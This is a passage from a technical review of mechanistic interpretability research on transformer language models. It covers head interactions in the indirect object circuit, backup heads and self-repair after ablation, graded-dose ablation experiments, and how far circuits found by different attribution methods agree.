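The interaction in the four-run formula covers everything outside one head. To study particular groups A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare the effect of corrupting both with the sum of the separate effects:

excess = N(A and B) − N(A) − N(B)

The excess is also the amount by which A's effect grows when B is removed. Its sign is opposite to that of the single-head interaction in the gate examples, so the excess is positive for two parts that substitute for each other and negative for two that need each other.

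They applied this to the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit and the 118 heads outside it. Corrupting the circuit heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Corrupting the circuit alone lowers it more on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Corrupting the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted. The excess between the two groups is therefore −2.52.

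The outside heads thus help the right answer while the circuit works and favour the wrong name when it doesn't. This also makes large ablation effects harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in the intact model. If the difference is similar on these prompts, a drop of 4.75 takes it below zero, and the part of the drop below zero measures a preference for "John" rather than further loss of the circuit's function.

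All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have a negative excess. This fits a chain in which an S-inhibition head has less to pass on once an earlier head is removed. L8H6 and L5H5 have the most negative excess, at −0.503.

Two heads can have a positive excess even if they can't replace each other. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have one. Corrupting L8H6 halves the harm done by L10H7, from 1.25 to 0.62, because L10H7 depends on what the S-inhibition heads do. The S-inhibition heads help the answer and L10H7 hurts it, so they can't replace each other. The researcher needs to know what the heads do before interpreting the sign.

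The greater-than task shows overlap more clearly. The researchers who first described its circuit in GPT-2 small presented the early MLP blocks as mostly a chain, and they did not ablate combinations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that mean-ablating MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374, MLP 2 by 0.517, and both together by 1.107. The combined drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 0.216, so each block partly compensates when the other is ablated. MLP 2 and MLP 3 also overlap, with an excess of 0.134.

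### Which heads are backups

The same calculation tests whether the eight documented backup heads matter more once the name movers are gone. The table gives each head's noising effect before and after Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted all three name movers.

| Head | Behaves like a name mover | Name movers intact | Name movers corrupted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H0 | Yes | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
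| L10H1 | Yes | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| L10H6 | Yes | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| L10H10 | Yes | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| L9H7 | No | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.03 |
| L10H2 | No | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| L11H2 | No | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| L11H9 | No | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.07 |

Three of the four heads that behave like name movers gain almost nothing. The two heads that gain the most behave differently from name movers, and more than half of L11H2's gain comes from no longer hurting the answer.

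L9H0 and L9H7 can't compensate for the loss of any name mover by changing their outputs. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and two of the name movers are in layer 9 and the third is in layer 10. The effect of L9H0 and L9H7 can change only if later parts of the network process the same outputs differently.

These heads are on the list because Wang and colleagues' 2% cut-off did not require a head's direct effect to have grown. A head with the same modest effect before and after the knockout would qualify. Gong and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking heads by how much their effects grew. Wang and colleagues also measured direct effects under mean ablation, whereas the table shows total effects measured with values from a paired prompt, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other.

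Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether backup heads stay idle until another head fails, as the word "backup" suggests. They moved the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 gradually from their values on one prompt to their values on a prompt with the names exchanged. An idle head would have a constant effect for part of the way and then respond. The effects of seven of the ten heads they tested in layers 10 and 11 changed almost linearly, and all seven helped the answer more as the name movers' signal weakened. Among the documented backups, L11H2 and L10H2 responded most, as in the table. L10H1 and L10H6 showed no detectable response.

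Ahmad and colleagues concede that their intermediate measurements show a smooth response but can't distinguish a straight line from other smooth curves. They found no sign of a switch. L10H2 fits the ordinary meaning of "backup" fairly well, since it contributes little at first and six times as much later. L10H1 and L10H10 are better described as weaker name movers. Their negative interactions show that they overlap with something in the clean run, though apparently not with the three name movers.

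### The number of combinations

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of any size. Noising every pair on 1,000 prompts takes about 10 million runs, and noising every triple takes 487 million.

Testing all pairs of heads is feasible in a small model. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so in GPT-2 small in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, using 2,048 pairs of prompts that repeat different names and so have different answers. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with those heads' outputs on the other prompt, and counted a success if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. No single head or pair of heads succeeded more than 90% of the time, but a set of three did. They also tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects.

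This result concerns only what heads do at the last token. Duplicate token and induction heads work earlier in the sentence, so the test can't detect them, and a three-head set doesn't replace the 26-head circuit. The number of heads needed also varies between similar models. Five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained from different random seeds, each needed two.

Showing that some set of heads is sufficient takes only one successful example. In larger instruction-tuned models, He and colleagues did this with 32 to about 45,000 interventions per claim. Showing that no smaller set works requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions in models with 56,280 to 165,600 pairs, or about two per pair. Two are often enough because a pair that succeeds on 90% of prompts would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time. But the model with 165,600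 pairs has 576 heads and therefore 31.7 million triples, so ruling those out at the same rate would take about 60 million interventions.

### What a greedy search misses

Most searches avoid this cost by scoring components individually and building up a circuit from the best ones. Using both directions catches simple redundancy and simple dependence, but a combination of the two can escape. Take a mechanism with two routes, each of which needs two parts:

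y = (a AND b) OR (c AND d)

Noising *a* has no effect because *c* and *d* still work, and denoising it has no effect because *b* is still missing. The interaction is therefore also zero, and the same holds for *b*, *c* and *d*. Testing pairs reveals the mechanism, since noising *a* and *c* breaks both routes and denoising *a* and *b* restores one. With three routes of three parts each, testing every pair in both directions would still find nothing.

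Many real components have small individual effects but are still detectable. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* reports near-zero patching scores for L9H9 and L4H11, −0.05 and −0.02, but pair-level contributions of 0.59 and 0.46. Testing every combination of the ten heads it studied took about 21 minutes on one processor. The choice of those ten relied on the circuit Wang and colleagues had already found, and a new behaviour has no known circuit to draw on.

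Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, compared a greedy search over heads with an exhaustive one. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with different counts of two symbols and recorded how the counts shifted its preference between two answer words. The greedy search adds one head at a time. Its score for each set gives equal weight to how much of the shift disappears when the heads are zeroed and how well patching them from the other count condition reproduces the shift.

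In pools of eight heads, Li and colleagues found that 17% to 31% of the additions they checked lowered the score, depending on the order of the symbols. Adding another relevant head during a greedy search therefore doesn't always help. Even so, the best set from the greedy search scored at most 0.043 below the best possible set from the same pool. That is reassuring about the search within a pool, but they had first screened the candidate heads by individual effect, which could have excluded heads that matter only in combination.

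### When patching and ablation disagree about a circuit

Restoring a behaviour by patching a set of heads doesn't imply that ablating those heads will remove it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified model in which each part adds its own contribution to a score. One reason is redundancy, as in the OR gate. Patching in any one of several redundant parts can be enough to give the right answer, but ablating only one leaves the answer right.

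Patching a head changes the score by the difference between its outputs on the two prompts, whereas zero ablation changes the score by the head's whole output on one prompt. A head that outputs 5 on both prompts has no patching effect but an ablation effect of 5.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) tested both interventions on the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each of five pairs of names, a greedy search chose six of 364 heads and MLP blocks whose clean values best restored the clean answer in the corrupted run. Khemais then zeroed those six components on both prompts and measured the remaining gap between the two scores.

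The last column below is the simplified model's prediction. If contributions add, patching changes the corrupted score by the parts' clean output minus their corrupted output, and zeroing the parts on both prompts shrinks the gap by the same amount. Zeroing should therefore remove the same share of the gap that patching restores.

| Names | Gap restored by patching | Gap left after zeroing | Predicted if contributions add |
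|---|---|---|---|
| Mary/John | 100% | 24.5% | 0% |
| Alice/Bob | 96.3% | 22.4% | 3.7% |
| Sarah/Tom | 99.9% | 16.8% | 0.1% |
| Anna/Mike | 100% | 76.1% | 0% |
| Lucy/Sam | 67.3% | 39.6% | 32.7% |

For Anna and Mike, the six parts fully restore the answer, yet removing them leaves 76% of the original gap between the two prompts' scores. The prediction already allows for the difference between swapping an output and zeroing it, so that difference can't explain the result. The parts must interact with the rest of the network. Other components may take over when these are removed, or the zeros may push later layers into abnormal states. Khemais's experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, and each row uses only one pair of prompts.

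The two interventions sometimes agree well. In one of the symbol orders that Li and colleagues tested, zeroing a single head removed 91% of the shift and patching it reproduced 97%. In the order hardest for their search, zeroing 12 heads chosen for both scores removed 66% of the shift, and patching them reproduced 76%. Zeroing 12 heads chosen by a simpler sensitivity ranking removed more (70%), but patching them reproduced less (65%), so the better set depended on the intervention.

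An ablation can also miss most of a behaviour if it removes too few heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined how much better GPT-2 models predict text they have already seen once in the prompt. Ablating five induction heads removed 61% of this improvement in GPT-2 small but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium. In the medium model, ablating 47 heads, including the same five, removed at least three-quarters. The other 42 heads may compensate when the five are ablated, or they may produce most of the improvement even when the five are intact. These totals are consistent with both explanations.

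The opposite disagreement also occurs. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a head in a Qwen model that does arithmetic with times. Ablating the head damages the answers, and restoring its activation repairs most of the damage. But moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt doesn't make the model add. The score of the addition answer rises, but it rises even more in a control that moves an activation between two prompts with the same operation. The transfer therefore gives no evidence that the head's activation carries the instruction to add.

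## Compensation after ablation in factual recall

An ablation score can understate a component's contribution even when the model has no substitute for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple case. A component P adds x to the logit of the right answer, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7x. Zeroing P also removes N's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, even though no other component has taken over P's function.

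Researchers use the term self-repair both for this case and for cases where a backup takes over. The difference matters for a circuit claim because a backup can produce the behaviour, whereas N only suppresses it.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found their backup heads on one type of sentence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, made the first systematic study of such compensation, using factual recall in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer DeepMind language model. Their 1,209 prompts were unfinished facts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured how each layer affects the logit of the model's top answer in two ways:

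- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit, with everything else held fixed.
- The total effect is the change in the logit when the layer's output comes from another prompt and later layers respond. They averaged over 15 replacement prompts.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer removes both its direct contribution and its input to later layers.

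To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

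Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. But Chinchilla 7B compensates for ablation even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation.

In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly adds 1.0 would have an ablation effect of about 0.3. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance across prompts. But almost all of that compensation came from MLP layers that subtracted less from the answer's logit, so it resembles the example of P and N more than a backup taking over. The growth of attention layer 20 is harder to classify, because some heads in a layer may add more while others subtract less.

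*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced one opposing component in detail, L10H7, which is the stronger of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, L10H7 attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", this lowers the logit of "love" and so makes "war" more likely. On the indirect object task, L10H7 lowers the logit of the right answer, because the name movers predict a name that is already in the prompt.

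Ablating the name movers leaves L10H7 with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct contribution changed, and the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total change. Some of the rest came from backup heads that had no large negative contribution beforehand, so both kinds of compensation can occur in the same model on the same prompts.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

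Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to general text. They tested Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using up to a million tokens per model, and defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and resample-ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

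Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete, and for a single head it varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, ablating a head that had been helping the right answer raised that answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism and identified two contributors.

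One is normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. A helpful head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. S falls to S′, and everything that remains is scaled up. For a head with no later components to respond,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

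If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect, even though no other component changed its output. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

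Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though their paper sometimes describes this figure as a share of self-repair. They treat the estimate as rough. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect and limited the result to between 0 and 100%, then averaged across tokens. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalisation fully compensates for the ablated head on 30% of tokens and does nothing on the others.

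The other contributor is a small set of neurons that oppose the ablated head, as N opposes P. In Llama-7B, the most compensating neuron in the last MLP layer offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the selected tokens, but this neuron differed between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of tokens. Picking the neurons that change most on each token exaggerates their importance, because many other neurons change slightly in both directions and partly cancel their effect.

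### Whether circuit membership survives

Rushing and Nanda argue that this bias may do limited harm to circuit discovery, which only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest. If two heads have true effects of 2.0 and 0.02, and self-repair offsets 70% of each, the measured effects are 0.6 and 0.006, so the researcher still keeps the right head.

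They add that the argument fails if repair is complete, or if it differs enough between heads to change which ones pass the cut-off. They expect complete repair mainly on narrow sets of prompts, which most circuit studies use. One example is the name mover L9H6, which ranks among the most harmful heads in GPT-2 small under noising.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues object to how all these studies measured compensation. Each study compared an intact model with an ablated one, which can't distinguish a component that switches on after a loss from one that responds in proportion to the missing signal. In October 2026 they proposed that the compensating components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablation reduces this opposition rather than switching the components on.

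Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. In every model, swapping the activations of one or two MLP neurons between the paired statements removed 53% to 57% of the right answer's lead over the wrong one. They call these neurons the core.

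They then set the core to values between and beyond its two natural ones. If a core neuron has activation *a* on the presented statement and *a′* on its partner, the dose λ of a replacement value v is

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

λ is +1 for the intact model, 0 at the midpoint and −1 for the full swap. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The table shows the dose each kind of replacement gives on the true statement.

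| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Mean over prompts, three-quarters of them true | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Activation from the false partner | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Zero ablation pushes the neuron far past the value that represents "false" here, so it doesn't simply remove the signal. Resample ablation gives a dose near +1 if the replacement comes from another true statement and near −1 if it comes from a false one. The dose from mean ablation averages 0 over a balanced set, but its magnitude reached 5.1 on some pairs in the experiments, because dividing by a small difference between partners gives a large dose. In all three cases, the data determine the dose rather than the researcher.

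This could account for some of the noise Rushing and Nanda saw, since they used resample ablation. Nobody has tested that explanation on general text, which has no matched partner to define the dose.

### Counterweights and relays

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of later units, which were mostly neurons along with some parts of attention heads. They swapped the unit's activation for its value on the partner statement, with the core set to the matching dose there, and recorded how much of the right answer's lead disappeared. A positive E means that the unit helps the right answer. Between the intact model and the full swap, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

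E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at the midpoint, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. Units with a negative γ are counterweights and those with a positive γ are relays.

One counterweight in Qwen, neuron 13033 in layer 27, has an own value of −1.78 and a γ of −1.16 on true statements. The line predicts contributions of −2.94 in the intact model and −0.62 after the full swap, and the measured values were −2.86 and −0.50. A researcher with only those two runs would see the neuron's contribution rise by 2.36 and might call it a backup, although it works against the right answer in both runs.

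Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict new measurements at +0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance. Beyond the full swap, the responses flattened and the lines no longer fitted.

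Seven of the ten heads tested in GPT-2 small responded almost linearly to the name movers' signal, all in the opposite direction. Six had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, while L10H7 had a slope of −0.89.

### What a straight line can establish

A straight line doesn't distinguish released opposition from a backup. In the OR gate from the toy examples, *a* is the core and *b* is its backup. While *a* is 1, removing *b* changes nothing. If *a* falls to 0.6, removing *b* lowers the output from 1 to 0.6, so *b* contributes 0.4. The contribution of *b* is always 1 − *a*, which is exactly linear in *a*.

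| Unit | Contribution | own | γ | Core intact | Core swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, which subtracts 0.7 of the core's output | −0.7*a* | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Backup in an OR gate | 1 − *a* | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

N and the backup both count as counterweights because their slopes are negative, but in the intact model N opposes the answer and the backup does nothing. The claim that components respond gradually therefore has broader support than the claim that they opposed the answer beforehand. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues feature in each model oppose the answer when the model is intact. But one attention-head unit in Mistral contributes about +0.22 in the intact model and +0.39 after the swap, according to its fitted line. With the name movers intact in GPT-2 small, L11H2 opposes the right name and L10H2 slightly helps it.

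The held-out predictions are also weaker evidence against a switch than they appear. For example, a unit might contribute nothing until the dose falls to 0, after which its contribution rises steadily to 1 at −1. A line fitted at the three original doses would predict 0.08 and 0.58 at the two new ones, where the true values are 0 and 0.5. The line would explain 89% of the variance at the new doses, near the top of the reported range, even though the unit switches on halfway through the dose range.

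Other figures do provide evidence against such a switch in the strongest units. Over all five doses, a line would explain only 78% of this hypothetical unit's variance, while the reported figures, pooled over each model's units, are 91% to 98%. The line would also miss the new values by 8% of the unit's range. The largest such error was between 1.4% and 2.4% for the featured units in Llama, Qwen and Mistral, but about 9% for the typical unit, so a switch remains possible in many of the weaker units.

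As in GPT-2 small, the new doses can't distinguish a straight line from other smooth curves. A quadratic curve predicted the new measurements better, with about a sixth of the line's squared error.

The choice of units also limits the conclusion. Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the rest of the network. They acknowledge that a component with no readable output could still switch on after an ablation. The units matter much more in some models than in others. After the full swap on true statements, removing the featured neuron's contribution reduced Gemma's remaining lead for the right answer by 31%, but Llama's by only 1.7%.

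### How much is normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the change in three featured neurons to normalisation, which looks hard to reconcile with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Ahmad and colleagues' main argument is sound, because rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number and so can't change its sign. On false statements, the contribution of one neuron in Gemma went from −0.72 to +0.61.

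However, one figure is a share of the change in a later neuron's contribution, while the other is a share of the ablated head's own direct effect. The interventions also differ. Deleting an output tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, but replacing it with its value on a partner statement doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result doesn't apply to deletion.

Gong and colleagues tested deletion using zero ablation in GPT-2 small. When they froze normalisation, the backup heads stood out more clearly because the other heads grew less. So the rescaling from normalisation after a deletion seems to slightly inflate many heads without creating the backup signal.

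There is also evidence of opposition in unablated models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector pointed partly against the previous one, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would be exactly opposite). Scaling one layer's output up or down changed the next layer's opposition roughly in proportion. The pattern was absent early in pretraining and appeared later, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

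Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, the model family where researchers first documented backup heads. So opposition between whole layers can't explain self-repair in GPT-2, but a single head such as L10H7 can oppose a signal without reversing the direction of its layer's total output.

### What a graded intervention adds

Measuring at several doses makes ablation results comparable. If the Qwen neuron's γ is −1.16, moving the core from +1 to +0.5 raises the neuron's contribution by 0.58, and moving the core from +1 to −1 raises the contribution by 2.32. Two studies that ablated the core in these two ways would report compensation that differs by a factor of four, until they accounted for dose, even though the neuron responds to the core in the same way in both. This method requires matched prompts and a known core, and each extra dose requires more runs.

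The shape of the response can also reveal a missing component. In GPT-2 small, the effect of L11H10, the other negative name mover, fell and then rose as Ahmad and colleagues weakened the name movers' signal. They suspected that L11H10 receives much of this signal through L10H7, which was changing at the same time. When they set L10H7 to the same dose as the name movers, L11H10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled, from −0.07 to −0.27. Ablating the name movers once would have given a single number for L11H10 and no sign that another head was involved.

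## Circuits from different methods compared with each other and with known circuits

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, one group of heads at a time. Most newer circuits come from automated methods that score every component or connection and keep those with the highest scores. Two such methods can produce circuits that both pass the usual tests but differ in their parts. Researchers usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 parts each that share 10 have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

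### Two gradient methods on the same tasks

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) is Hanna and colleagues' version of integrated gradients, which interpolates the whole prompt's embeddings from corrupted to clean in a few steps. A variant interpolates the activations instead. RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit backwards that keeps the total the same from layer to layer. RelP needs only one backward pass.

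Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran both methods on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks included the indirect object task, addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores as that example's circuit. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

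EAP-IG and RelP scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, and the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Two random circuits that each contain a tenth of the components would overlap by about 0.05, so the methods agree to some extent. But the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, more than the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task did.

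Much of this comes from MLP blocks, which EAP-IG scores highly whatever the task. In the two Gemma models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, and a single-example circuit has room for 23 components. Any two sets of 22 MLP blocks drawn from those 26 share at least 18, so their overlap is at least 0.69 regardless of the task.

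Arora, Acharya and colleagues (*Matryoshka Attribution*, 2026) also found that methods differ mainly in how they rank MLP blocks. They compared component rankings from many attribution methods with those from their own method, which learns its scores by training. The gradient methods that did poorly on their benchmark ranked MLP blocks differently from their method but attention heads largely the same. The stronger methods, which included exact patching and a relative of RelP, ranked both similarly to theirs. This fits Nanda's early observation that the gradient approximation is worst for large activations, since an MLP block usually changes the residual stream much more than one head does.

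### What ablating the circuits adds

Li and Subramani also tested whether the circuits affect the model's accuracy by zeroing each task circuit and measuring the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing any tenth of a network does some damage, so they also zeroed a random set of the same number of heads and MLP blocks from outside the circuit. They counted only the extra loss from ablating the circuit, compared with the random set, as evidence that the circuit matters.

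On five of the six tasks, ablating the circuit clearly did more damage than ablating the random set. The exception was Boolean logic, where the same components recurred across examples but ablating them did little more damage than ablating the random set. The control is least convincing for the Gemma models. If a circuit contains 22 of the 26 MLP blocks, only four remain outside it, so no random set drawn from the rest can match its composition.

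They then tested each task while ablating the circuits of the other five. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is ablated. The next table shows this gap and the circuits' consistency, for whole components and for single MLP neurons.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
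|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that is also in the task circuit | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |
| Overlap between the two methods on one task | Both | 0.23 | 0.16 |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's EAP-IG circuit hurts a task about as much as ablating its own. A circuit can therefore beat the random control because it contains parts the model needs for any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the marker at the beginning of the text.

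Neuron circuits are much more specific, except on the indirect object task, where zeroing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. However, few of the same neurons recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

To look for task-specific components, they split each pair of circuits into a shared part and the parts exclusive to each task. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So a component-level circuit can contain a task-specific mechanism, but comparing the circuit with a random set of components doesn't show whether it does.

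### Different parts and the same mechanism

Two circuits with low overlap can both be correct. In the OR gate from the toy examples, a circuit with only *a* and a circuit with only *b* both reproduce the output, though they share nothing. A circuit can also overlap heavily with a correct one and still fail. If ten connections form a chain and a circuit leaves out one of them, its overlap with the full chain is 0.9, but no information gets through. Hanna and colleagues found in 2024 that in real models, too, circuits that overlap heavily can differ in faithfulness, which is how well they reproduce the model's behaviour.

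Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that researchers often mistake different lists of connections for different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which the input contains a sequence such as "A B C D" and later repeats "A B C", and the model should continue with "D". The tokens came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixed control. They ran ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

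The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In the four larger models, the connections found in most bands' circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also didn't break the computation. Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC finds one of a set of interchangeable circuits. ACDC behaves similarly on the OR gate, where the search order determines which redundant input it keeps.

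Their tests could have missed a real difference, so they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and the other for recalling a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and their original tests detected the difference.

These results weaken any argument that relies on low overlap alone. They don't establish that EAP-IG and RelP found the same mechanism in Li and Subramani's experiments, because the 75 circuits all came from one method. A shared core recovers nearly all the performance, which suggests that many of the differing connections are minor additions rather than alternative routes. A comparable test for two methods would run the connections they share as a circuit, then add each method's remaining connections and see whether performance improves.

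A test of a circuit has to keep only the connections selected for that circuit. Makou and colleagues found that a common shortcut, keeping every outgoing connection of any selected component, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The extra connections can make two quite different circuits both look complete.

### Selected heads and measured effects

Exact interventions on single heads provide another check on a circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, ran this check on two transformers trained to choose the next step of short logical proofs. Each model had 1,024 heads. One was dense, and the other was sparse, with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. For each of nine tasks, they took the ten heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit and counted how many were among the 100 heads whose removal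 or replacement changed the model's loss the most.

| Effect measured by | Dense model | Sparse model | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 31 of 90 | 46 of 90 | 8.8 of 90 |
| Activation patching | 32 of 90 | 39 of 90 | 8.8 of 90 |

There are 3.5 to 5.2 times as many matches as expected by chance if the ten heads were a random sample of all 1,024. But the selected heads are concentrated in certain layers. If the heads with large effects are in the same layers, picking heads at random from those layers would also beat chance. The criterion is lenient too, and in three of the four comparisons most of the selected heads were not in the top 100.

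Ties caused a larger problem when Sheng and Fu compared the dense model with the sparse one. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which produced almost all of the apparent agreement between the models. Under this rule, the two models' top-ten lists overlapped by 0.67 on prompts that both models solved. The overlap fell to 0.03 when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random. Ranking heads by their measured effects gave an average overlap of 0.006, which corresponds to one shared head on one of the nine tasks.

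Methods agree much more when one is designed to estimate what the other measures. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching on the same prompts in Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads and 45 of their top 50. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, presumably because many heads have effects near zero. Li and Subramani's correlation of 0.36 may exaggerate disagreement for the same reason, but near-zero effects can't explain their overlap of 0.23, which covers only high-scoring components.

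### How well a method agrees with itself

Some disagreement between methods comes from the choice of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) computed the exact patching effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt of an indirect object dataset. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the gradient approximation added more variation.

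Averaging over prompts reduces this uncertainty. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if it equals the mean. A connection with a large effect would still be detectable in either case. But a circuit search must also choose among thousands of connections with small, similar scores, and slight changes in those scores can move many connections across the cut-off.

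Méloux and colleagues measured the consequence by drawing 100 new samples with repetition from the same prompts and running EAP-IG on each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. The average was 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Surprisingly, new prompts changed the circuits less than resampling old ones did. This may be partly because a sample drawn with repetition contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, so it provides less information than its size suggests. The average for paraphrases also excludes subject–verb agreement, so the averages don't cover the same tasks.

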